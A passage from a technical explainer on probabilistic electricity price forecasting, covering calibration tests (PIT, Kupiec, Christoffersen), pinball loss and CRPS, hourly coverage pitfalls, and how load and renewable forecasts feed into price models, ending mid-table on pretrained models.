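Quantiles do not have this problem. Because the transformation preserves the order of prices, the 95% quantile on the transformed scale converts exactly to the 95% quantile in euros. But the conversion magnifies estimation errors, most of all in the tails. An error of 0.1 on the transformed scale becomes about 3 EUR/MWh near the median, 30 EUR/MWh near a price of 380 and 300 EUR/MWh near 3,000. Such errors are also likely in the tails because extreme prices are scarce.

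The transformation also changes how heavily each error is penalized when the model is fitted. A forecast of 380 when the price turns out to be 480 is an error of 0.29 on the transformed scale, and so is a forecast of 80 when the price turns out to be 89. The two errors are penalized equally, although the first costs someone buying the same amount of electricity about eleven times as much.

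## How calibration is tested and what an average can hide

### The probability integral transform

Because a single price proves very little, forecasters record where each price fell within its own forecast and look at many hours together. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the forecast gave to prices at or below the one that occurred:

PIT = F(y),

where F is the forecast distribution and y the price. The invented Wednesday forecast had a 75% quantile of 76 EUR/MWh, so a price of 76 has a PIT of 0.75. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of all PIT values should lie between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A histogram with ten bars should then be flat.

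When it is not flat, its shape indicates what is wrong with the forecast. The table assumes normally distributed prices and a forecast with only one fault.

| Fault in the forecast | Share of PIT values in the lowest bar | Share in the highest bar | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half the true spread (overconfident) | 26% | 26% | U |
| Twice the true spread (too wide) | 0.5% | 0.5% | Hump in the middle |
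| Centre too low by half a standard deviation | 4% | 22% | Rising to the right |

Real models show these faults. In *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) drew PIT histograms for four models that forecast German prices in 2024 after training on neighbouring markets. Two of the four, including the pretrained model Moirai, were clearly overconfident. A third, ChronosX, tended to forecast prices too low.

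Many models produce a few quantiles instead of a full distribution. Forecasters can then plot a reliability diagram, which compares each quantile's stated probability with the share of prices that fell at or below it. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two. If 88% of prices fall at or below the 95% quantile, the difference for that quantile is 0.07.

Poor forecasts can also produce a flat histogram. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a different distribution, and compared several forecasters. An ideal forecaster knew each true distribution. A "climatological" forecaster always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes. "Hamill's forecaster", from a 2001 example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chose at random between a forecast that was too high,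 one too low and one too wide. All three had practically flat histograms, although every forecast from Hamill's forecaster was wrong and the climatological forecaster's intervals were 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

### Coverage and the Kupiec and Christoffersen tests

Coverage is easier to explain to a user than a histogram, but a forecaster needs to know how far it can stray from the target by chance. The Kupiec test answers this. It comes from banking, where regulators check whether losses exceed a bank's stated limit too often, and Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, sets out the formula. Suppose x of N prices fall outside the interval, the intended miss rate is π and the observed rate is p = x/N. The test statistic is

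LR = 2 × [x × log(p/π) + (N − x) × log((1 − p)/(1 − π))].

The statistic is zero when the two rates agree. If the forecast is calibrated and the misses are independent, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so forecasters usually reject calibration above that value. For one hour of the day over 364 days, a 90% interval should miss about 36 prices. With 50 misses, the statistic is 5.1 and the forecast fails the test. It passes with 26 to 48 misses, or coverage between 86.8% and 92.9%.

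The Kupiec test uses only the number of misses, not when they happen. Suppose an interval misses 36 prices in the year, as intended, but 16 of those misses come the day after another miss. The chance of a miss is then 44% the day after a miss and 6% the day after a hit. The forecaster is too slow to widen the intervals when the market becomes volatile. The Kupiec statistic is still almost zero, so the test does not reject the intervals.

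The Christoffersen test takes Kupiec's statistic and adds a second one, which measures whether the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous forecast missed. In this example the sum is about 35, far above the threshold of 5.99, so the forecast clearly fails.

For day-ahead prices, the test should compare the same hour on successive days, not successive hours of one day. The forecaster predicts all of a day's hours at once and cannot learn from a miss at 18:00 before forecasting 19:00, so even ideal forecasts will often miss both.

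In *From electricity prices to profits* (2026), a study of German and Spanish prices, one method passed the Kupiec test for 95% coverage in only 8.3% to 25% of cases, and another passed in 91.7%. If each case is one hour of the day, the second method failed in two hours out of 24. A perfectly calibrated method would fail 1.2 of 24 tests on average at the usual 5% level, so two failures are not a concern. In the Irish market, *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found that none of its plain quantile regression models reached their intended 80% coverage.

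Passing a coverage test is weaker evidence than failing one. A forecaster whose true coverage is 87% would pass the test for 90% coverage on 364 days more than half the time. In simulations, Lopez ran the Kupiec and Christoffersen tests on 250 daily forecasts of a 1% quantile from seven wrong models. The Kupiec test rejected five of the seven models less than a third of the time, and the Christoffersen test did only somewhat better.

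### Pinball loss and CRPS

Coverage treats a price one euro outside the interval and a price 500 euros outside it as the same miss. It also gives no credit for narrow intervals. Scores take both into account. The pinball loss scores a forecast q of the quantile with probability τ:

- τ × (y − q) if the price y is at or above q,
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the price is below q.

If a 95% quantile forecast is 120 EUR/MWh and the price turns out to be 300, the loss is 0.95 × 180 = 171. If the price is 80, the loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2. The loss per euro is 19 times as large when the price is above the quantile as when it is below, which discourages forecasters from setting the quantile too low. Setting it too high also raises the expected loss. Raising the quantile by one euro adds 0.05 to the loss when the price is below it and subtracts 0.95 when the price is above it. On average, these effects cancel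 when the price is below the quantile 95% of the time, so the true 95% quantile has the lowest expected loss.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole distribution. It is

CRPS = ∫ (F(u) − 1{u ≥ y})² du,

where 1{u ≥ y} equals 1 for values u at or above the actual price and 0 below it. Suppose a forecast gives equal probability to prices of 40 and 80, and the price is 80. Between 40 and 80 the forecast distribution is at 0.5 and the indicator is 0, so the CRPS is 0.5² × 40 = 10 EUR/MWh. For a point forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error, so a forecast of exactly 60 would have scored 20. An equivalent formula is

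CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|,

where Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the forecast. In the example, this gives 20 − 10 = 10.

The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all probabilities from 0 to 1. In practice, forecasters average over a grid such as the 99 percentiles and multiply by two. Lipiecki and Weron warn that some studies of electricity prices leave out the factor of two and still call the result CRPS, which makes it half the true value. Their examples include the 2023 paper on distributional neural networks by Marcjasz, Narajewski, Weron and Ziel, which introduced a model that many later studies use as a benchmark. A reader comparing numbers across papers could conclude that one model is twice as good as another when the two perform equally well.

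Comparing the CRPS with the mean absolute error of the median is a rough way to spot a halved CRPS. For a calibrated normal forecast whose spread never changes, the CRPS is 71% of that error. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested seven forecasts on British prices, and the ratio is between 70% and 75% for all of them. A reported CRPS of about 35% of the mean absolute error has therefore probably been halved.

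The CRPS also depends on the quantiles used to compute it. Agrawal and O'Sullivan use eleven, from 5% to 95%, so an absurd 99% quantile would not affect the CRPS they report.

### 90% overall and 65% in the evening

Suppose a model issues 90% intervals for every hour. In the 20 calm hours of the day, they contain 95% of prices. In the four evening hours, they contain only 65%. The coverage over the whole day is

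(20 × 95% + 4 × 65%) / 24 = 90%,

exactly as intended. Over 364 days the model misses 874 prices, and 510 of them are in the evening, where a calibrated model would miss 146. A battery operator who sells in the evening faces three and a half times the stated risk of a price outside the interval. Someone who buys only at night pays for caution that is not needed.

The overall Kupiec test cannot detect prediction intervals that are too narrow in the evening and too wide in calm hours if the total number of misses is right. The PIT histogram for all hours together can also look flat, because the surplus of extreme values in the evening offsets the shortage in calm hours. Separate histograms or coverage figures for each hour would reveal the problem.

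Agrawal and O'Sullivan found good average coverage but poor coverage of high prices when they forecast all 8,759 hourly prices of one British auction in 2025. One model used regression to turn LEAR forecasts from three estimation windows into quantiles. Its 90% intervals contained 89.3% of all prices but only about three (6%) of the 52 prices above 200 pounds per megawatt-hour. A recurrent neural network had similar overall coverage, 89.5%, and contained 12% of the high prices. A quantile regression forest, which builds its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions, contained 71% of them. Despite this gap, the difference between the neural network's CRPS (5.59) and the forest's (5.85) was not statistically significant.

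However, the 6% figure makes the model look worse than it is. Even a perfect forecaster misses more often among the highest prices, because prices above the upper quantile are usually high. If the invented Wednesday distribution were correct for every hour of the year, its 90% interval would still end at 110 EUR/MWh and contain none of the prices above 110. Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes also rewards people who always predict extremes, a related problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Agrawal and O'Sullivan chose the 200-pound threshold before looking at the test year, which prevents cherry-picking, but even a perfect forecaster would still miss more often above that threshold.

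The comparison with the forest is better evidence. The forest covered far more of the same 52 prices, even though its intervals were slightly narrower on average (36.6 pounds, compared with 37.4 for the LEAR-based model). Much of the width of the LEAR-based model's intervals was therefore in the wrong hours. Still, 52 hours is a small sample, and many of them probably belong to the same few cold spells.

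A fairer test groups hours by something the forecaster knew before the auction. In the British data for 2023 and 2024, 40% of prices were above 150 pounds when the forecast residual load was at least 30 GW. A good forecaster's 90% intervals should contain 90% of the prices in those hours, whatever the prices turn out to be.

### Calibration on average, by group and given the forecast

The weakest common meaning of "calibrated" is calibration on average, which requires a flat PIT histogram over all hours combined. Calibration by group requires a flat histogram within each hour of the day, weekday or range of forecast residual load.

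Auto-calibration, or calibration given the forecast itself, is a different and demanding requirement. Across all the occasions on which the forecaster issued a particular distribution, the prices should follow that distribution. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, show that auto-calibration implies all the other kinds they consider, but they judge it "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" for outcomes such as prices. A model that takes in new load and weather forecasts every day almost never issues the same distribution twice.

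Forecasters can check parts of a forecast's calibration. For example, they can take the hours in which the forecast 95% quantile was close to 120 and check whether about 95% of prices in those hours were below 120. For a yes-or-no event the check is complete, because the forecast is a single probability. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a negative price on 200 occasions, about 60 of those prices should be negative. This checks how often prices are negative but not how far below zero they fall. Wessel and Allen found a German model with a nearly flat PIT histogram that was miscalibrated within the negative range.

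Auto-calibration does not guarantee calibration by hour. Suppose a forecaster issues the long-run distribution of all prices for every hour of the year. Prices follow that distribution given the forecast, so the forecaster is auto-calibrated, but the distribution is wrong for 19:00 and for sunny afternoons. Resin and colleagues compare only forecasts and outcomes, and note that conditioning on further information gives a stronger requirement. For electricity prices, the hour is the obvious information to add.

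### How much a year of data can show

Each extra condition leaves fewer prices to test. If the true coverage is 90% and the misses are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage over N prices is √(0.9 × 0.1 / N).

| Prices tested | N | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of the day, one year | 364 | 1.6 points |
| One hour of the day, one quarter | 91 | 3.1 points |
| One hour on one weekday, one year | 52 | 4.2 points |

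A year of data is enough to detect the evening coverage of 65%, which is about 16 standard errors below 90%, but not to reliably distinguish 90% from 88% at a single hour. For 19:00 on Mondays, even a measured coverage of 83% could easily be due to chance. Among all 168 combinations of hour and weekday, several will probably look bad even if the forecasts are perfect.

Pooling all 24 hours gives 8,736 prices and, if the hours are independent as the formula assumes, a standard error of only 0.3 points. But a cold, windless day can push most of that day's prices out of their intervals together, so the true standard error is between 0.3 and 1.6 points. A Kupiec test on the pooled hours will reject good forecasts too often because it counts one bad day as many separate failures.

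### Why 24 good hours do not make a good day

Besides runs of negative prices, the dependence between hours affects the costs of a factory that runs around the clock and pays the day's average price, and how much a battery earns from the difference between two prices.

Suppose each hour's price has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh, and the correlation between any two hours is 0.7. The standard deviation of the daily average is 16.9 EUR/MWh. A forecaster who treats the hours as independent would calculate it as 20/√24 = 4.1 EUR/MWh and issue a 90% interval of ±6.7 EUR/MWh around the expected average. That interval would contain the actual average on only 31% of days.

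For the battery, the same mistake has the opposite effect. The 20:00 and 14:00 prices tend to rise and fall together, so the difference between them has a true standard deviation of 15.5. Assuming independence gives 28.3, which makes the battery's income look nearly twice as uncertain as it is.

Averaging the CRPS over the 24 hours cannot reveal either mistake, since it depends only on the separate hourly distributions. The energy score can. It has the same form as the second CRPS formula, but Y, Y′ and y are now whole days of 24 prices and the absolute difference becomes the straight-line distance between them:

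ES = E‖Y − y‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖.

*From electricity prices to profits* reports it alongside the CRPS. A simpler check is to simulate many possible days, calculate the quantity of interest for each, and draw a PIT histogram of that quantity. A battery operator could do this for the difference between the evening and midday prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan acknowledge that their forecasts are separate hourly distributions, so their coverage figures do not show whether a battery operator could rely on the forecasts to schedule a whole day.

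### Do proper scores favour sharpness over calibration?

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast's expected score is worse. The CRPS is strictly proper. In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) nevertheless argue that proper scores often reward sharpness over calibration and so lead to overconfident forecasts.

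This claim has only limited mathematical support. Suppose prices are normally distributed and the forecast has the right mean but the wrong standard deviation.

| Forecast standard deviation, relative to the true one | Coverage of the 90% interval | Increase in expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75% | 2.6% |
| 1.0 | 90% | none |
| 1.3 | 97% | 1.9% |

A forecast distribution that is 30% too narrow gets a slightly worse CRPS than one that is 30% too wide, so in this case the CRPS does not favour sharpness. But both penalties are small. Coverage can fall from 90% to 75% while the CRPS worsens by only 2.6%, which a slightly better forecast of the centre could easily offset. Someone who chooses between models by CRPS alone may therefore pick an overconfident one because it is better in other ways.

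Lettner and colleagues tested the claim on the same price data as in their longer study. A neural network called NHITS first produced several slightly different point forecasts for each hour, and a second stage turned them into quantiles. They trained the second stage with either the pinball loss or a loss that Chung and colleagues proposed in 2021. The 2021 loss directly penalises quantiles whose coverage is wrong and adds a penalty for overly wide intervals.

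| Training loss | CRPS | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Calibration loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Calibration loss, with training batches grouped by weekday and hour | 21.74 | 0.274 |

The loss designed for calibration gave a calibration error two and a half times as large as the pinball loss did. One would expect the opposite if the pinball loss were the cause of poor calibration. But the experiment does not show that the pinball loss is better, because the two setups used different architectures. The second stage was a separate linear regression for each hour and quantile with the pinball loss, and a neural network with two hidden layers for each hour with the calibration loss. Lettner and colleagues also gave calibration and sharpness equal weight, whereas Chung and colleagues had tuned the balance. Any of these differences could explain the result,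 as could the dependence between successive prices, which Lettner and colleagues suggest as a reason.

A second experiment in the same paper is a cleaner comparison because it used three different proper scores to train one kind of model, a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. Training on the logarithm of the probability density gave a CRPS of 31.51 and a calibration error of 0.219. Training on the energy score gave 25.08 and 0.156, and training on the CRPS gave 24.87 and 0.145. The choice of score clearly mattered, but the version with the best CRPS also had the best calibration, so the experiment showed no sign of a trade-off. All three versions forecast poorly, however. In the longer study, simply using the last 28 prices at the same hour as the forecast distribution gave a CRPS of 19.90.

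Even the pinball-trained model's quantiles were off by almost 11 percentage points on average, which is a lot for a model trained on a proper score. Lettner and colleagues explain in the longer study that a proper score's guarantee concerns the expected score over all possible outcomes and all possible forecasts. But a real model minimises its average score on a limited set of past prices, and it can only choose among the distributions it can produce.

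Scarce data lead to overconfidence because a model partly fits the noise in its estimation window. Suppose a linear regression with 20 coefficients is fitted to 56 days by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising a proper score. Even if the true relationship is linear with normal errors, the errors inside the window will be too small and the errors on new days will be larger. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, a nominal 90% interval covers only about 70% of new prices.

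A model that is too simple can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data, as in the evening example above. If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 EUR/MWh in the 20 calm hours and 21 EUR/MWh in the four evening hours, but the model has to use the same interval width all day, the pinball loss is lowest for an interval of about ±19.6 EUR/MWh around the expected price. This interval covers 95% of calm prices and 65% of evening prices. Penalising wrong average coverage would not help because the average is already 90%, so the model needs an interval width that can change with the hour.

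Finally, the market can change after training. Lettner and colleagues trained their models on prices from October 2018 to the end of 2022, which included the energy crisis, and tested them on 2024. If a model has learned a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh and the true value rises to 30, its 90% interval covers only 73% of prices, even if it was well calibrated on the old data.

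## How load forecasts improve a price forecast

### From gigawatts to euros

Most consumers pay a fixed tariff, so they use almost as much electricity when the wholesale price is 300 EUR/MWh as when it is 30. The demand curve is therefore nearly vertical, and when load changes, the clearing price moves along the supply curve. *Deep Distributional Time Series Models and the Probabilistic Forecasting of Intraday Electricity* (Klein, Smith and Nott, 2020) explains that supply curves usually have a kink, and that prices spike when load briefly exceeds the level at which the kink lies.

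The two-curve picture describes the German auction well, even though the real algorithm is more complex. *The Impact of Renewable Energy Forecasts on Intraday Electricity Prices* (Kulakov and Ziel, 2019) cites an earlier analysis in which the published curves crossed within one euro of the official price in 99.8% of cases.

In the middle of the supply curve, many plants have similar costs, so an extra gigawatt raises the price by only a few euros. Near the top, where spikes occur, it can raise the price far more. The same error in a load forecast can therefore be harmless in one hour and costly in another. Take an invented hour in which a forecaster expects a load of 45 GW but considers 40 and 50 GW possible:

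| Load (GW) | Probability | Price (EUR/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1/4 | 60 |
| 45 | 1/2 | 80 |
| 50 | 1/4 | 160 |

The expected load is 45 GW, and the price at 45 GW is 80 EUR/MWh. But the expected price is

¼ × 60 + ½ × 80 + ¼ × 160 = 95 EUR/MWh.

The gap of 15 euros exists because 5 GW of extra load raises the price by 80 euros, while 5 GW less lowers it by only 20. A straight supply curve would produce no gap. The price distribution is also skewed upwards, although the load distribution is symmetric. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction in enhancing day-ahead electricity* (Uniejewski and Ziel, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a smooth curve, in an example where the price at the expected load is 92 EUR/MWh and the expected price is 122.44 EUR/MWh.

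A better load forecast narrows the price distribution. Suppose the possible loads were 42.5, 45 and 47.5 GW, with prices halfway between those in the table. The possible prices would then be 70, 80 and 120 EUR/MWh. The expected price would fall to 87.5 EUR/MWh, and the standard deviation would halve from 38 to 19 EUR/MWh.

Supply curves can be steep at the bottom too, where plants pay to keep running. Kulakov and Ziel illustrate this with a market where wind and solar output is 2,500 MW below forecast. The shortfall changes the price more when demand is 5,000 MW than when it is 23,000 MW. Their paper concerns intraday prices, but a steep supply curve has the same effect in the day-ahead auction.

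Like wind, load affects the day-ahead price only through the expectations bidders hold at noon. The three loads in the example are therefore best understood as quantities buyers might request. An official load forecast helps a price forecaster because it is close to what buyers expect.

### Why residual load matters more as wind and solar grow

When wind and solar farms produced little, load alone roughly determined how far up the supply curve the auction cleared. In Germany it no longer does. Uniejewski and Ziel put the renewable share of demand there at 95% on 29 December 2023 and below 7% on 30 November. If load had been 60 GW on both days, a model that used only load would have treated them alike, even though the other plants would have had to supply about 3 GW on the first and 56 GW on the second.

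Load still matters because an extra gigawatt of load has the same effect on residual load as a missing gigawatt of wind, and load is still hard to predict. When Uniejewski and Ziel turned official German forecasts into distributions, the best method had a CRPS of 0.61 for load, 0.47 for wind and solar together, and 0.79 for residual load. If errors in the load and renewable forecasts were unrelated, the expected CRPS for residual load would be about √(0.61² + 0.47²) = 0.77. This is close to 0.79, so the errors seem to be nearly independent, with load contributing the larger share.

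A modeller can enter residual load as one variable or enter load, wind and solar separately. A single variable forces a gigawatt of wind to have exactly the opposite effect on price of a gigawatt of load. Separate variables let the effects differ in size, which is plausible because wind often blows in neighbouring countries at the same time and reduces their need for German exports. But separate variables also add coefficients to estimate from the same data.

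### Where load enters the expert regression and LEAR

The expert regression combines a few past prices and weekday terms with exogenous variables. In the version that Uniejewski and Ziel use for Germany, the exogenous part for hour h of day d is

β₇ × load(d, h) + β₈ × solar(d, h) + β₉ × wind(d, h) + β₁₀ × coal + β₁₁ × gas + β₁₂ × oil + β₁₃ × carbon,

where load, solar and wind are day-ahead forecasts and the last four are closing prices from two days before delivery. If β₇ is 3 EUR/MWh per gigawatt, a load forecast that is 4 GW higher raises the price forecast by 12 EUR/MWh.

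Their LEAR-type model for the same hour is

price(d, h) = β₀ + Σ [aᵢ × price(d − 1, i) + bᵢ × price(d − 7, i)] + Σ [cᵢ × load(d, i) + eᵢ × load(d − 1, i)] + the same two sums for solar and wind + yesterday's lowest and highest price + fuel and carbon prices + weekday terms + error,

where each sum runs over the 24 hours i. This gives 205 inputs, of which 48 are load forecasts, 24 for the day being predicted and 24 for the day before.

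Including yesterday's load forecast lets a model adjust yesterday's price for the change in load. Suppose the price at 18:00 yesterday was 140 EUR/MWh with a load forecast of 49 GW, and today's load forecast for that hour is 45 GW. The expert regression includes yesterday's high price but not the high load that caused it. LEAR can give today's load forecast a coefficient of 6 and yesterday's a coefficient of −6, which lowers the price forecast by 6 × 4 = 24 EUR/MWh for the 4 GW drop.

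Load in other hours can also affect an hour's price. A plant that has to run at 18:00 may already be running at 16:00, and a pumped hydro plant may save its water for the evening. The expert regression has no input for either effect, but LEAR can use the 18:00 load forecast to predict the 16:00 price.

Both models are linear in load, although the supply curve is not. The best straight line through the three prices in the invented hour has a slope of 10 EUR/MWh per gigawatt. It predicts 45, 95 and 145 EUR/MWh where the true prices are 60, 80 and 160, so it is 15 EUR/MWh too low at both ends and 15 EUR/MWh too high in the middle. Adding max(load, 45) as an input would fix this, because the regression could then use a slope of 4 below 45 GW and 16 above it.

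### What load adds to the calendar

Much of a load forecast is predictable from the calendar, and the weekday terms already account for that part. The load forecast adds information only where it differs from what the calendar and past prices imply. If load at 18:00 on a Wednesday in January is usually 62 GW and the forecast for a very cold Wednesday is 66 GW, the useful part of the forecast is the extra 4 GW.

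In an ordinary least-squares regression, the load coefficient depends only on the part of load that the other inputs cannot predict (the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem). This does not hold exactly for the LASSO. If a weekday term and a load forecast carry the same information, the LASSO may keep either one and set the other's coefficient to zero, so a zero load coefficient does not prove that load is irrelevant.

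Load forecasts help most when the weekday terms are inaccurate, such as on public holidays, during heatwaves and cold spells, and on the Friday after a holiday, when many people take the day off.

Comparing a model that uses past prices and calendar variables with one that also uses load measures how much load improves the forecast. The correlation between load and price would overstate this benefit because it includes daily and weekly patterns that the calendar variables already explain.

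### Adding load and renewable quantiles

Official load forecasts are single numbers. If the expected price depends on the whole distribution of load, as in the invented hour, giving a price model that distribution might improve it. Uniejewski and Ziel tested this on German prices from the end of 2017 to 2023. Their basic models already contained the usual forecasts of load, wind and solar, so the test measures the benefit of adding load quantiles beyond those forecasts.

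They created the quantiles from the official forecasts and the previous 364 days of forecast errors. Historical simulation adds a typical past error to today's forecast. If load was more than 3 GW above the forecast on 5% of past days, the 95% quantile is today's forecast plus 3 GW. Conformal prediction does much the same with absolute errors, which makes the intervals symmetric. Quantile regression fits a straight line for each quantile,

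q(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ) × point forecast,

so the intervals can widen when the forecast is high. As a control, the authors also used a transformation with no information about forecast errors. It replaces the point forecast with max(point forecast, threshold) for many thresholds, which lets a linear model follow a bent supply curve.

The table shows the root mean square error (RMSE) of the price forecasts, in EUR/MWh, after adding 201 such values for residual load. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors raise it disproportionately.

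| Added inputs | Expert regression | LEAR-type model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.86 | 24.17 |
| Historical simulation | 26.63 | 24.15 |
| Conformal prediction | 26.64 | 24.15 |
| Bent transformation | 25.67 | 23.93 |
| Quantile regression | 23.92 | 22.75 |

Quantiles from quantile regression reduced the error of the LEAR-type model by 5.9%, while those from historical simulation made almost no difference. Load quantiles alone, from quantile regression, reduced the error only to 23.92, while wind quantiles alone reduced it to 23.62.

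Uniejewski and Ziel conclude that uncertainty about load and renewables is essential information for predicting prices. But the expected-price argument is weaker for a regression than for a model that calculates a price from a supply curve, because a regression learns from past pairs of load forecasts and prices. If hours with a forecast of 45 GW had an average price of 95 EUR/MWh, the regression can learn that average directly, without a load distribution. Quantiles would add information if they indicated that tomorrow's load is more uncertain than usual for a forecast of 45 GW. These quantiles cannot do so, because on any one day each is a straight-line function of the point forecast, which the model already has. Two days with the same point forecast and fitted lines get the same quantiles, even if the weather is settled on one and stormy on the other.

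This explains why historical simulation fails. It forms each of its 201 quantiles by adding a separate offset to the point forecast, and these offsets change only slowly as old days leave the window.

Quantile regression differs in two ways. First, the authors refit the lines every day, so the slopes change over the 728 days used to estimate the price model. Because each quantile's slope changes differently, a price model that combines the quantiles can vary its response to residual load over time. That response changed enormously during the energy crisis, which was part of the test period. Errors from the crisis weigh heavily in the RMSE because the authors did not apply asinh or a similar transformation. Second, the fitted lines for neighbouring quantiles sometimes cross, so the authors sort the values back into order. Sorting turns straight lines into bent ones, which again helps a linear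 model follow the supply curve.

The bent transformation achieved about a sixth of the improvement in the LEAR-type model and 40% of it in the expert regression. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the shape of the supply curve, and much of the rest could plausibly come from the drifting response. Keeping the quantile lines fixed over all 728 days would test this directly. If the improvement disappeared, the changing slopes would be responsible, not uncertainty about load.

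Two further results fit this explanation. First, the RMSE kept falling with more quantiles, from 23.61 with five to 22.75 with 201. Five quantiles already describe a load distribution fairly well, but 201 give a regression much more flexibility. Second, the LASSO selected extreme quantiles most often. Uniejewski and Ziel attribute this to the importance of rare events such as very low wind. But the extreme quantiles are also the noisiest and differ most from the point forecast, so the LASSO might select them even if rare events had no special role.

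A forecaster can use this improvement in accuracy whatever its source, but the study measured it only for point forecasts. The study did not produce price distributions, so it cannot show whether load quantiles improve their calibration or tails.

### Correcting the operators' load forecasts

Official load forecasts have predictable errors. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues, 2023) compared German forecasts with actual load from 2016 to 2019. The forecasts were too low by 881 MWh per hour on average, and the bias ranged from 299 MWh in 2018 to 1,555 MWh in 2016. They tended to be too low on weekdays and too high on Saturdays, and an error in one hour usually continued into the next.

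The correction used no weather data. It combined the average error for each of the 168 hours of the week over the past year with a time-series model that predicted the remaining error from recent errors. Each corrected forecast used actual load only up to the end of the previous day. From 2017 to 2019, the correction reduced the load forecast's mean absolute error from 1,691 to 1,254 MWh and its mean squared error by 38%.

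They then put both versions into a model that calculates the cheapest way to meet demand in 23 European markets and uses the cost of one more megawatt-hour as the price forecast. The mean squared error of the German price forecast fell by only 1.75%, so load errors were evidently a small part of the model's total error.

The price forecast improved most on weekdays and in peak hours. Between 20:00 and 8:00 it hardly improved, although the load forecast improved a great deal. This supports the supply-curve explanation, since load is usually higher in peak hours and the curve is steeper at higher load.

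Möbius and colleagues also divided the hours of each year into fifths by price. In 2018 and 2019, the mean squared error fell by nearly 15% in the second most expensive fifth. In the cheapest hours, it rose in all three years. This comparison is less convincing because the correction raised the load forecast by about 755 MWh on average, so it tended to raise the price forecasts too. Higher forecasts usually look more accurate in hours that turn out expensive and less accurate in hours that turn out cheap, even if they contain no new information. The comparison between peak and off-peak hours avoids this problem because a forecaster knows in advance which hours are peak hours.

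A regression might benefit less from the same correction. If the official forecast is always 1 GW too low, the regression's intercept can compensate, and weekday terms can absorb a bias that differs between Tuesdays and Saturdays. The cost-minimising model cannot do this, because it treats the forecast load as actual load. A regression would need correction only for changes in the bias, such as the rise from 299 MWh in 2018 to 1,223 MWh in 2019.

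The forecasts other bidders use also matter. If they all relied on the uncorrected official forecast, a more accurate load forecast could be a worse guide to the auction price. Correcting the official forecast made prices somewhat easier to predict, which suggests that many bidders had better forecasts than the official one.

This study, too, evaluates only point forecasts. The same group later forecast price distributions in *A hybrid model for day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (Watermeyer, Möbius and colleagues, 2023). They used the corrected load forecasts in a similar cost-minimising model, then statistically corrected the resulting prices and turned them into quantiles, with separate coefficients for peak and off-peak hours. The 90% intervals were wider between 8:00 and 20:00 than at night, which Watermeyer and colleagues attribute to the steeper supply curve at high load, the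 cost of starting plants and uncertain solar output. In peak hours, the 95% quantile was slightly too low, with 6.3% of prices above it instead of 5%. The wider daytime intervals fit the supply-curve explanation, but they do not show how much the load forecasts contributed to the distributions.

### Demand quantiles and the upper tail in Australia

Klein and colleagues measured how load forecasts affect forecast price distributions. The Australian system operator forecasts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of demand and updates them every half hour. Klein and colleagues added these quantiles to models that forecast half-hourly prices in New South Wales 24 hours ahead, and they tested the models on prices from May to December 2019.

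Their best model was an echo state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and only its output layer is fitted to data. They combined it with a separately estimated price distribution so that its forecasts could have a long upper tail. All scores refer to log(price + 1,001), with prices in Australian dollars. Adding 1,001 keeps the logarithm defined down to the market's price floor of −1,000.

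| Measure | Without demand quantiles | With demand quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss, 95% quantile | 0.0048 | 0.0045 |
| Pinball loss, 5% quantile | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| CRPS | 0.0144 | 0.0146 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 84.5% | 82.6% |

Adding demand information improved the upper tail of the price forecast by about 6% but made the distribution as a whole slightly worse, and both differences were statistically significant. The intervals were already too narrow, and their coverage got worse. In a second model with a different error distribution, the demand quantiles raised coverage from 46.2% to 53.9% but did not improve the 95% price quantile.

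An improvement confined to high prices is consistent with the supply curve, since demand matters most when supply is tight. But the logarithmic scale reduces the weight of large price jumps in the scores. A jump from 100 dollars to 14,000 is 139 times as large as a jump from 100 to 200 in dollars, but only 30 times as large on the logarithmic scale. A generator that earns much of its income during spikes would give them more weight than these scores do.

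The demand forecasts may explain part of the loss elsewhere. Actual demand was below the forecast median 62.5% of the time, so the operator tended to forecast too high. Each model was also fitted to only three months of prices and refitted once a month, which left few price spikes for learning how demand and price are related.

### Pretrained models with and without outside inputs

In July 2026, Pan and Ezzat published a more direct comparison. They ran four pretrained models with and without exogenous variables and scored their quantile forecasts. The models had been trained on other data and received no further training on electricity prices.

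The first dataset came from the 2014 forecasting competition, in which load forecasts were the only outside inputs. Each model's rating is relative to the organisers' benchmark, which scores 0%, and higher ratings are better.

| Model | Rating without load forecasts | Rating with load forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS | −9.0% | 62.8% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Chronos 2 | 61.2% | 62.8% |
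| TOTO 1.0 | 63.5% | 62.3% |

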